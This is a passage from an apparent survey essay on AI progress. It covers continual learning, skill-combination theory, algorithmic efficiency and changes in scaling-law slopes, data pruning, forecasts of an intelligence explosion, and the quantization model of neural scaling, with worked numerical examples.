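Patel did find that models learned within a session. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and became useful once it had seen his rewrites, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Some products summarise a long session so that the model can continue from the summary. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

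*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026) reproduces a later essay in which Patel turns this into an argument about the effort of training models for each task. A biologist told him that her work included judging whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a laboratory would need one training pipeline for the way it prepares its slides and another for its next small task, while a person can learn both without one. He also saw developers' spending on training models to use web browsers and Excel as a sign that they did not expect models to learn such things on their own soon.

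Patel considers an obvious answer, that a developer can teach a skill once and give it to every user, which is far cheaper than having each user's copy learn it separately. He agrees about browsers and other common tools, but thinks most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. The economics do differ, because a million users can share the cost of teaching a model to use Excel, while only one laboratory benefits from a model trained on its slides.

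Patel is much more optimistic about the long run. If models could learn on the job, copies of one model could work throughout the economy and pool what they learned, so a single system would in effect learn every job at once. He thought such a system might become superintelligent even without better algorithms. In June 2025 he gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person does.

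Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that the lack of continual learning matters so much. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that a model keeps the skills it acquires in training, and that these are already far broader than any person's. It can also learn from its context, the text it is given to work with. A million tokens of context can hold what would take a person days or weeks to read. Amodei thought these two abilities might be enough for systems as capable as "a country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least come close. He also thought there was a good chance that continual learning would be solved within a year or two.

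As evidence, Amodei pointed to programming, where few customers complained that the model had not spent a year at their company. Patel replied that programmers have an unusual advantage because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei took this as support for his view: if reading the codebase gives a model what a new employee needs six months to learn, context can replace learning on the job. The exchange supports storing knowledge outside the weights where people write down what matters, but Patel's video editors learn their employer's taste over months, and most of that is not in any file.

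Others think no special effort is necessary. *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects ordinary scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. In his view, models would accumulate capability by moving further along the scaling curve.

### Combining skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023), the best-developed theory of combination, also starts from the scaling laws. It treats each piece of text as drawing on several skills picked at random from a long list. It measures a model's competence at a skill by how often the model correctly answers questions about texts that use that skill, and it assumes that errors on these questions fall in proportion to excess loss. Since each skill appears in many texts and alongside many other skills, a model with few errors overall cannot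 be bad at a large share of them. The same reasoning applies to combinations of skills. If scaling divides the excess loss by k, the theory gives the same estimate for the larger model's competence at combinations of k skills as for the smaller model's competence at single skills.

A simplified calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a model gets any one skill wrong 10% of the time, and its errors on different skills are independent. On a task that needs two skills, it makes at least one error 19% of the time. If training halves the error rate on each skill to 5%, the error rate on two-skill tasks falls to just under 10%, about the original rate for a single skill.

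On the re-fitted Chinchilla law, halving the excess loss takes about 49 times the compute. A model that handles single skills well would therefore need about 49 times the compute to handle pairs equally well, and about 2,400 times to handle sets of four. Although the number of skills per task grows slowly with compute, the number of possible tasks grows quickly, since 1,000 skills form about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion sets of four. No developer could collect examples of every combination, but if the theory is right, a model can learn to handle them without seeing them all.

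This is a strong reason to think that small improvements in loss can be very valuable. It gives weaker support to the idea that progress will take less compute, because the larger model still needs as much as the scaling law predicts. Most of the 41 billion sets are also useless.

The theory led to a test called *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which repeatedly picks k skills at random from a list of language skills, such as using a metaphor, and asks chatbots to write a short text that uses them all. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills at once. Using simple probability calculations, the team concluded that GPT-4 was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training, and so was doing more than repeating patterns from its data.

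The strength of that inference depends on how rare the skills are. A list of 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, and ten trillion tokens of text contain about 100 billion paragraphs of 100 tokens each. If each skill appears in 1% of paragraphs, independently of the others, a given set of five would appear together about ten times. If each appears in 0.5%, the expected number is about 0.3, and most sets would never appear. A modest error in the assumed frequencies, or a tendency for some skills to occur together, can change whether the training text contains most of the sets, so the team's description of the result as "suggestive" seems right.

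A 2024 follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, reports on small models that researchers trained further on texts written by GPT-4, which combined up to three skills. The models became better at combining four and five skills, although they had seen no examples with that many. They also improved with skills that the researchers had left out of the extra training. This is closer to accumulation than what the original test showed, because practice on some combinations helped with others. But the examples came from a much stronger model, so the result does not show that a system can improve in this way by itself. Writing a paragraph that contains five rhetorical devices is also very different from doing a useful job.

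### When reuse beats diminishing returns

A small model helps to show what the case for accumulation needs to establish. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose an agent carries out a long series of tasks, and what it learns from each makes later ones cheaper, so that the nth task costs n^(−b) times as much as the first. The exponent b measures how strongly reuse cuts costs. If b is zero, nothing carries over. Suppose also that the agent's owner gives it the most valuable tasks first, so that the nth is worth n^(−s) times as much as the first. Compared with the first task, the return per unit of cost on the nth is then

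n^(−s) / n^(−b) = n^(b − s)

This rises as n grows only if b is greater than s.

If b = 0.3, the cost of the latest task falls by about 19% each time the number of tasks doubles. The tenth task costs half as much as the first, and the hundredth a quarter. All hundred together cost about 35 times as much as the first, instead of 100 times. A 19% fall is plausible, since in 1936 the engineer T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed per aircraft fell by about 20% with each doubling of production.

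For a large number of tasks N, the total cost is roughly proportional to N^(1−b), so the number of tasks a budget covers grows as the budget to the power 1/(1−b), which is 1.43 here. Doubling the budget covers about 2.7 times as many tasks, instead of twice as many if nothing carries over.

Whether the owner gets 2.7 times as much value depends on s. By the same reasoning, total value grows as the budget raised to the power (1−s)/(1−b), as long as s is below 1.

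| s | Value of the hundredth task (first = 1) | Its return per unit of cost (first = 1) | Effect of doubling the budget on total value, b = 0.3 | The same with no reuse, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.0 | × 2.7 | × 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.5 | × 2.4 | × 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.0 | × 2.0 | × 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.4 | × 1.6 | × 1.4 |

Reuse helps in every row, but returns still diminish in the last one. The optimists therefore have to show both that an agent saves money by reusing what it has learned and that the value of successive tasks falls more slowly than their cost.

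Researchers can measure b fairly directly by giving the same new task to an agent with stored experience and to a fresh copy of it, then repeating the comparison as the experience grows. The comparison has to count the resources used to store, check and look up what the agent has learned. Measuring s is harder because s depends on what people will pay for, and it could even be negative. If a job requires twenty skills and an employer will pay only for the whole job, the twentieth skill is worth more than the nineteen before it. Ord's concession about reliability rests on the same idea.

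### What could stop accumulation

Interference between skills would reduce b, and might make it negative. If a developer prevents forgetting by repeating old material, each update requires more training as the model learns more. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for over 35 years, and there is some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton calls it "totally curable" with ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop. But Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning, a Google design that updates some layers quickly and others slowly, probably just makes a model forget a little less.

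Knowledge outside the weights is safe from overwriting, but an agent can fail to find it or misapply it. Patel's lost optimisation is a small example, since the summary left out the lesson. In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) therefore count a robot's experience only to the extent that the robot can still retrieve it and use it in a new scene.

Accumulation may itself have diminishing returns, even if a system forgets nothing and retrieves everything. In the essay that Grilo reproduces, Patel expects the first thousand copies of an AI consultant to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would notice much that the others had missed, and would not be surprised if learning followed a power law in the number of copies at work. *EdgeBench* (2026) finds that average performance levels off as agents spend longer on a task. Nie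 and colleagues propose that the amount of teaching a robot needs for each new task falls as a power law towards a floor.

The illustration already contains a power law, since with b = 0.3 each halving of the cost takes ten times as many tasks. A floor on the cost weakens the argument more. If a tenth of the first task's cost is fixed and only the rest shrinks with experience, then with s = 0.1 the return per unit of cost rises until about the 15,000th task, where it is two and a half times its initial value, and then falls.

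## Whether better methods change the slope or only shift the curve

Ord argues that a better algorithm reduces the compute needed to reach every point on the scaling curve by the same factor, without changing the slope. Hoffmann and colleagues hoped that new methods would raise the exponents. A worked example shows how much this difference matters.

In the re-fitted Chinchilla law, excess loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.178. One hypothetical improvement triples efficiency, so that a training run achieves what used to take three times as much compute. Another raises the exponent to 0.2 but makes no difference at 10^20 operations. The table shows the compute-equivalent gain of each, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match it.

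| Training compute (operations) | Gain from tripled efficiency | Gain from the better exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 3 | 1 |
| 10^22 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 10^24 | 3 | 3.1 |
| 10^26 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 10^28 | 3 | 9.7 |

A team that tested both methods at 10^24 operations would think them equally good. At 10^21 operations, the better exponent is equivalent to only a third more compute, so the team might well discard the method that has it.

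Repeated shifts can still add up to a large improvement. Tripling efficiency once removes 18% of the excess loss. Tripling it every year for ten years multiplies efficiency by about 59,000 and removes 86% of the excess loss, even with no additional chips.

### How fast the curve has shifted

The best-known estimate of these shifts, and the basis for the threefold annual gain that Ord cites, is Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues took the published scores of 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fitted a version of the Chinchilla equation in which each passing year multiplies the effective number of parameters and tokens. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). Over nine years,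 the central estimate gives a gain of roughly 20,000 times.

In an equation of that form, progress can only shift the curve. The team also estimated how much of the total came from the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. They compared the equation's predictions for transformers and for other models of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and put the transformer's contribution at a factor of about 7, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. They saw no clear slowdown in progress after the transformer arrived.

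Epoch has since measured progress with benchmarks as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., late 2025) puts many tests on a single scale and finds efficiency improving faster than the 2024 estimate, though broadly in line with it. Benchmark scores also reflect reasoning training done after pretraining, and sometimes a developer's efforts to do well on a particular test. Neither affects pretraining loss, so faster progress on benchmarks doesn't necessarily mean that the loss curve has shifted faster.

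### The transformer and the slope

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the sources of the efficiency gains Epoch had estimated. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. Together these innovations accounted for a factor of less than 10. Others that the team found in the literature multiplied this by less than another 10, for a total under 100. Epoch's estimate for the whole period was about 22,000, so more than 99% of the estimated gain was unexplained.

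The team suspected that some innovations help large models more than small ones, so they trained transformers and LSTMs over a range of sizes. LSTMs, the leading language models before 2017, process text one token at a time and compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token in its context. The team subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best runs of each type that used at least 10^16 operations.

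The two lines had different slopes. To reach a loss of 3.4, adjusted for the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a loss of 2.5 it needed 29 times as much, and at the compute levels developers used in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a likely reason in 2020. Their LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, where there is more earlier text to retain.

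Other changes had benefits that stayed about the same at every scale. These included switching from SGD, an older optimiser, to the popular Adam, and from an old-fashioned transformer to a modern one. When the team allowed for the effects of scale, they could account for a factor of 6,930, most of it from the switch to transformers.

That total depends on extending lines fitted to small runs across many orders of magnitude, and nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of GPT-4 to check it. The difference in slope is better supported, since the gap nearly quadrupled between the two loss thresholds. A gain that grows with scale can't be described by one number, which also helps explain why estimates of the transformer's value disagree so much. Ho and colleagues used a factor of 7 in their calculation, although Gundlach and colleagues quote 60 from the same study and 20 to 50 from another, for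 runs of around 10^19 operations.

A developer can even change the slope without changing the architecture, by dividing compute differently between model size and training text. Gopher's developers followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to spend most additional compute on a larger model. According to the re-fitted Chinchilla law, Gopher used about twice as much compute as a well-allocated model would have needed for the same loss. If developers had kept following that advice up to 10^26 operations, they would have trained a model with 13 trillion parameters on 1.25 trillion tokens, using about eight times as much compute as necessary. In the long run, a developer who follows this rule gets a compute exponent of 0.27 × 0.366, or about 0.10, because the amount of text grows too slowly, compared with 0.178 under the rule from Hoffmann and colleagues.

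Ord's assumption therefore fits most refinements to transformers but not two of the largest advances of the past decade. Both are hard to repeat, because developers can correct the split between parameters and data only once, and improving the slope as much as the transformer did would take another invention of equal importance. Some theorists doubt that such an invention is possible, because they think the structure of the data fixes the exponent.

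### Choosing the data

If the data does set the slope, a developer might improve it by choosing the data more carefully. A simple puzzle shows how large the effect could be. A machine has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows whether one number is above or below it. With a thousand random examples, the machine can typically narrow the cut-off to an interval about 1/500 wide. Almost all of those examples are wasted because they fall far from the cut-off. If each example instead falls in the middle of the interval still in doubt, ten are enough to narrow it to 1/1,024. The uncertainty shrinks as a power law in the number of random examples but exponentially in the number of well-chosen ones.

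In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues proved a result of this kind for the perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. A "student" perceptron learned to copy a "teacher" from labelled examples, some of which the team discarded before training, a step known as data pruning. Keeping the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary between the two classes, worked best when data was plentiful, while keeping the easiest worked best when it was scarce. If the team kept a smaller fraction of the examples as the original collection grew, reducing it in the right way, the student's error fell exponentially with the number of examples it trained on.

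The theory has two limits. If the measure of difficulty is imperfect, the exponential improvement eventually reverts to a power law. Pruning also requires a large collection of examples to choose from. In the cut-off puzzle, a machine choosing from a fixed collection needs about a thousand examples to have one near each of the ten midpoints. A developer who prunes can train on much less data but still has to collect nearly as much, so pruning saves compute without relieving a shortage of text.

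In experiments with images, the team found that error fell faster than a power law over part of the range they tested. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, most existing ways of ranking examples worked poorly. The team's own method, which needed no labels, let them discard about a fifth of the photographs without losing accuracy.

Researchers working on text have found useful but smaller gains. In *When Less Is More*, Marion, Üstün and colleagues (2023) ranked documents by how well another language model predicted them. Models trained on as little as 30% of the documents outperformed models trained on all of them, and this simple ranking beat more elaborate ones. In *D4*, Tirumala, Simig and colleagues (2023) removed near-duplicates and chose a varied subset of the rest, which made training a 6.7-billion-parameter model about 20% more efficient. In *Perplexed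 by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) used a 125-million-parameter model to choose text for a 3-billion-parameter one. The larger model needed up to 1.45 times fewer steps to reach the same performance as without this selection. If efficiency triples each year, a 1.45-fold gain equals about four months of progress.

None of these experiments shows a better exponent for language, which would require comparing pruned and unpruned text over a wide range of scales. The benefit of a fixed filter can even shrink as compute grows. A strict filter leaves less text, so a large training run has to repeat it more often, and the model learns less from each repetition. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for captioned images, the strictest filters were best for small runs and looser ones were best for large runs.

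### Curves that bend

So far the question has been which straight line a method follows on logarithmic axes, but the line itself may bend. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed an equation that allows this. With a single bend, or "break", it can be written as

excess loss = k · C^(−p) · (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−q·f)

C is compute and k is the coefficient. Well below the break, the last factor is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent p. Well above it, the exponent is p + q. The constant d sets where the break comes, and f sets how gradual it is. Multiplying by more factors of the same form adds more breaks.

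The team fitted the equation to many published results in vision and language, and it extrapolated better than the alternatives on most of them. The equation can also describe patterns that a plain power law cannot, such as error that falls, rises and falls again, or a sudden improvement at arithmetic.

Each break in a broken scaling law adds three constants, which makes forecasting harder. Suppose two curves share an exponent of 0.178 and have a fairly gradual break (f = 0.5) at 10^26 operations. After the break, one steepens to 0.278 and the other flattens to 0.078. At 10^24 operations, their excess losses differ by about one part in 100,000, too little for any experiment to detect. At 10^28, the flatter curve's excess loss is 2.5 times the steeper one's. A researcher with data only up to 10^24 would have no grounds for choosing between them. Caballero and colleagues accept that data from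 before a break may be of little use in predicting what comes after it.

The plain power law avoids this problem only by assuming no breaks. Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that even then, equally good fits can produce very different forecasts. A plot of loss against time is also not enough to tell whether the slope has changed or the curve has shifted. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes an OpenAI series in which loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The faster decline might reflect a bend, a series of shifts or more compute.

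### Doubling efficiency again and again

For anyone planning investment, whether shifts in the curve can keep pace with its slope may matter more than whether the slope can change. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that shifts must keep pace if scaling is to continue. Lu separates the compute in a scaling law, which Lu calls "logical compute", from the energy, time and hardware a developer uses to carry it out. Logical compute is the work a standard model would require with every parameter active and all arithmetic at the same precision. Efficiency is the logical compute a developer gets from each joule of energy.

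On this view, engineers mostly make it more efficient to move along the curve and rarely change the curve itself. Better chips, lower-precision arithmetic, networks that use only some of their parameters at a time, and software that keeps the chips busy all raise efficiency. Lu treats total efficiency as roughly the product of these four, so a 19% improvement in each would double it.

Lu then asks how far a constant yearly budget of energy and hardware can go. If efficiency doubles β times a year, the total logical compute after t years, relative to the first year's worth at the start, is

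1 + (2^(βt) − 1) / (β ln 2)

Raising this to the power −κ, where κ is the compute exponent, gives the fraction of the original excess loss that remains. Lu's plot uses κ = 0.063. The table applies the formula over ten years, using both that value and the 0.178 from the re-fitted Chinchilla law.

| Growth in efficiency | Compute after ten years | Excess loss left, exponent 0.063 | Excess loss left, exponent 0.178 |
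|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 11 | 86% | 65% |
| Doubling every 24 months | × 90 | 75% | 45% |
| Doubling every 16 months | × 347 | 69% | 35% |
| Tripling every year | × 54,000 | 50% | 14% |

People associate Moore's law with a doubling every two years. Training algorithms for image recognition doubled in efficiency every sixteen months between 2012 and 2019, by an earlier estimate. Lu also cites a 280-fold fall over two years in the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, but warns that this measures the cost of using a model and cannot be compared directly with the other rates.

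In the first row, compute grows elevenfold even with no gain in efficiency, because the formula adds each year's computing to everything done before. This assumes that a developer keeps training the same model for a decade. A developer who starts each model from random weights can use only the current year's computing, and would make no progress under a constant budget and constant efficiency. If efficiency doubles every two years, starting afresh leaves about 56% of the excess loss at the Chinchilla exponent, compared with 45% when training continues on the same model. Lu doesn't present the formula as an argument for accumulation, but it measures the benefit of carrying learning from one model to the next.

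The main claim is close to arithmetic. Halving excess loss takes 1/κ doublings of compute, which is 5.6 doublings at an exponent of 0.178 and nearly 16 at 0.063. Those doublings have to come from efficiency unless the budget grows, in which case some can come from buying more compute. Lu offers no law that guarantees the doublings will continue. The argument also holds the exponent fixed and counts new architectures as efficiency gains. That works for methods that run a standard model with less compute, but it would not describe the move from LSTMs to transformers.

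### Whether research gets harder

The doublings come from research, and if the easy improvements come first, each new one should take more research than the last. But AI systems now do some of that research, and better systems can do more of it. Some people expect this to lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that people use the related term "recursive self-improvement" in very different senses, which has caused much confusion.

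Many economic models of the process depend on a single number, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the total amount of research done so far has to double to make algorithms twice as efficient, r is 1, and if it has to quadruple, r is 0.5.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling the software's efficiency doubles the rate of research. If r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research, then each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows. If r is 1, the pace stays the same. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and progress accelerates.

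The first attempts to measure r favoured acceleration. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares growth in software efficiency in several fields with growth in the number of researchers and concludes that efficiency probably grew faster.

### Naam's case against an explosion

By contrast, Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and science fiction writer, expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, but not in a self-sustaining explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he compares measured progress with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff. His measures include the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizons, the length of task a model can complete. He also models the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement, and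 estimates that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

On a simple reading of that figure, each unit of progress leads, through better AI researchers, to another 0.1 to 0.2 units, which lead to a little more, and so on. In total, this adds 11% to 25% to the progress that people, money and chips would have produced without the loop. That is a useful gain but far from an explosion, which would require each unit to lead to at least one more.

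The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, summarises its supporting arguments in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The arguments are that AI can automate only short pieces of research, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, that accelerating would take exponentially more compute and money, and that AI progress had shown no sign yet of speeding up.

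The last of these soon became outdated. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree with Naam that an explosion is unlikely but find that progress has accelerated. They argue instead that each unit of progress has become more expensive and that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam had acknowledged the possibility of being wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

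Another objection to Naam's argument about exponential costs is that an index score may be the wrong quantity to plot, since ECI has no natural unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every tenfold increase in resources adds ten points. Measured in points, returns diminish steeply. But if every ten points make the tasks a model can complete 20 times longer, task length grows as resources to the power 1.3, so doubling the resources more than doubles task length. If ten points only quadruple task length, the power is 0.6 and returns diminish. The plot of ECI against resources is the same in both cases. Naam doesn't rely on the index alone, because he converts ECI scores into time horizons, but he also argues that real research is much harder than the tasks in METR's tests.

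The choice of index matters much less for the strength of the loop itself. That strength is the extra research that a point of ECI makes possible, multiplied by the number of points each unit of research adds, so the points cancel. Overturning Naam's main estimate therefore requires better evidence about the links in the loop, not just a different index.

### Davidson's account of the loop

Some of that evidence came in November 2026, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought who already took the possibility of an explosion seriously, uses the assessment in *Updates from METR report* (2026) to examine the loop one link at a time.

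He starts with the link from more capable AI to more research labour. The useful work AI did at Anthropic grew quickly, while the AI's capability rose by only about two years' worth of normal progress. He had expected so much extra labour to require a larger rise, so he now thinks the link is much stronger than he had thought.

More labour then has to produce more research overall, and it may not if researchers are waiting for chips to run their experiments. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed, and METR attributed most of the increase to AI, while training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson takes this as evidence against the view that extra labour hardly helps unless compute also speeds up. But he finds a milder version more plausible, in which a shortage of compute limits progress only once progress is several times faster than today. A doubling is too small to test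 that, so he revised his view of this link only slightly.

Earlier data on this point are inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied four leading laboratories from 2014 to 2024 to see whether researchers can make up for a lack of compute. In their basic model, labour could replace compute fairly easily, but it could not once they accounted for useful experiments needing more compute as the best models grow.

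The last link runs from research back to capability. Davidson thinks some of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than expected, so he slightly raised his estimate of this link. He adds that sceptics cannot easily dismiss the whole report, because if AI labour did not cause the acceleration, the same research must have produced more progress, unless something else, such as hiring, had also sped up. Whether the cause was AI labour or more productive research, part of the loop is stronger than it seemed. He regards the evidence as real but far from overwhelming, and thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

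METR's figures allow a rough comparison with Naam's. In the passage Smith quotes, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress doubled in speed and AI caused four-fifths of the increase, AI alone made it 1.8 times as fast. In the simple series above, each unit of progress would have to lead to 0.44 more. That feedback is at least twice as strong as Naam's figure implies, but less than half as strong as an explosion would require. The comparison covers one company over a short period in which compute was also growing, and it relies on an internal index and on data that METR could not publish in full.

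### When more compute flatters the algorithms

Some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale, which complicates all of these estimates. In a second essay that month, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) considers a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers it and then scales up, the measured gain grows without any new ideas. In an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, compute would stay nearly constant, so the extra gain from scaling up would not occur. An estimate of r based on recent history would then be too high.

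Davidson thinks the error is small, because companies probably compare new algorithms with ones only a few months older. In his example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and another with 3 × 10^25 the next. The older algorithms would have needed 10^26 operations to match the second model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the new algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the true gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold. He guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from the first kind of calculation, and he urges companies to publish the second.

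The better exponent in the first table of this section supports him over short intervals. If compute grows fourfold a year, the gain from that exponent rises by only about 4% in three months, but it more than doubles over a thousandfold increase in compute.

Even a modest correction could matter, though, because the outcome depends on whether r is above or below 1. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is about 24% smaller than one of 3.3. A correction of that size would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, changing the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown. Davidson stresses that he made up the numbers, so they show only how sensitive the forecast is.

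Other research could also push progress over the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes feedback between areas of research and the extra money a growing economy can spend on research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors led to explosive growth within six years.

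In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord argues that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time each round of AI self-improvement takes quickly approaches zero. If the first doubling took six months and each later one took 0.71 times as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 20 months. If the doublings instead took 6 months, then 3, 2, 1.5 and so on, growth would still be faster than exponential, but the total time would have no limit, so growth would not reach infinity at any date. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so an AI system doing the research could not shorten the rounds indefinitely if it had to wait for each new model to finish training.

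## Why loss follows a power law, and whether skills explain it

Researchers disagree about why loss follows a power law, and the reason determines whether the slope of the fitted curve can change. Some think the exponent comes from the data. Predicting text takes many skills, a few needed constantly and most needed rarely, and on this view the exponent depends on how quickly the skills' frequency drops off. Developers could then improve the slope by improving the data. Others think the exponent comes from how networks learn, in which case better data would shift the curve without changing its slope, as Ord assumes.

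### Smooth curves from sudden learning

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers the best-known skill-based explanation. It proposes that predicting text breaks down into "quanta", indivisible pieces of knowledge or skill such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list. The model assumes that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most useful skills first, and that how often a skill is needed to predict text falls as a power law in the skill's rank.

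Suppose text calls for the kth most common skill with frequency

p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

and that lacking a skill adds the same amount to the loss each time. A model that has learned the first n skills pays only for the rest, so its excess loss is proportional to the sum of their frequencies:

excess loss ∝ p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ∝ n^(−α)

The loss follows a power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly. The jumps are too small to see because the nth skill removes only about α/n of the remaining excess loss. If α is 0.35, the 100th skill removes about 0.35% of it.

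Model size and data affect loss by limiting n, the number of skills a network learns. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size, and the parameter exponent is α. If a network needs a minimum number of examples to learn a skill, a dataset of D tokens is enough only for skills whose frequency is above a threshold proportional to 1/D. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the data exponent is α/(α+1), which is always lower than α.

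To check the derivation, the team invented a task called multitask sparse parity, in which they knew the skills and set their frequencies. Each input is a string of zeros and ones, and the first part indicates which of 500 puzzles to solve. To solve a puzzle, the network has to determine whether the number of ones in three particular positions, out of 100, is odd or even, and it has to learn which positions matter. With α set to 0.4, networks learned individual puzzles suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. However, the exponent for training steps was 0.45, well above the predicted 0.29. Rare puzzles took longer to learn than common ones, but the difference was smaller than their frequencies implied.

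The evidence from language is weaker. The team took 10,000 tokens that a small model predicted confidently and grouped those that would adjust its parameters in similar ways. The model belonged to Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Many of the groups had a recognisable theme, such as increasing a number in a sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24. The team had expected −1.08 and put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But they calculated the expected slope from an exponent for total loss, while the derivation concerns excess loss. The re-fitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.348 for parameters would imply a slope of −1.35, which fits the measurement just as well. On the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. The groups suggest that models have something like separate skills, but the group sizes are too uncertain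 to test the theory.

Michaud and colleagues call universal discreteness probably their riskiest assumption. Loss on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at just one. They explain this by supposing that most tokens draw on many skills, but a smooth learning process might explain it more simply. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same two exponents from a model in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, so the exponents alone are not evidence that skills are learned suddenly.

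### An exact solution for a small network

The 2023 derivation describes what a network has learned but leaves out the training process. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) modeled that process for the parity task by replacing the network with equations they could solve, in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*.

In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which stand for the two layers of a network. While both numbers are small, neither has much effect on the other. As one grows, it speeds up the other, so the skill stays near zero, rises quickly and levels off. No input requires more than one skill, so each skill follows its own equation:

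fraction learned = 1 / (1 + A · e^(−g · p_k · t))

Here t is training time, A depends on the starting point, and g depends on the learning rate and the size of the target. Time appears only multiplied by the skill's frequency p_k, so a skill half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

The team added up all the skills to derive the exponents that Michaud's group had sketched, along with the coefficients and the conditions under which each law holds. They also found a compute exponent of α/(α+2). The general formula for dividing compute between parameters and data, ab/(a+b), gives the same exponent when a is α and b is α/(α+1).

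They then calibrated the model on a real network learning a single puzzle, fitting one constant each for time, data and size. The data constant, for example, was 800 examples per skill. With no further adjustment, the model predicted roughly when a two-layer network learning five puzzles would acquire each skill as training time, data or network width increased. A transformer trained on a similar task also took longer to learn rarer skills, as the equations predict.

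The match was imperfect. The real network took longer than the model to finish learning a skill once it had started, and it learned less from a few examples of a rare skill. More importantly, both the task and the model consist of independent skills, so their agreement shows that the mathematics works when skills are separate, but not whether language consists of separate skills.

### More skills, less effect on loss

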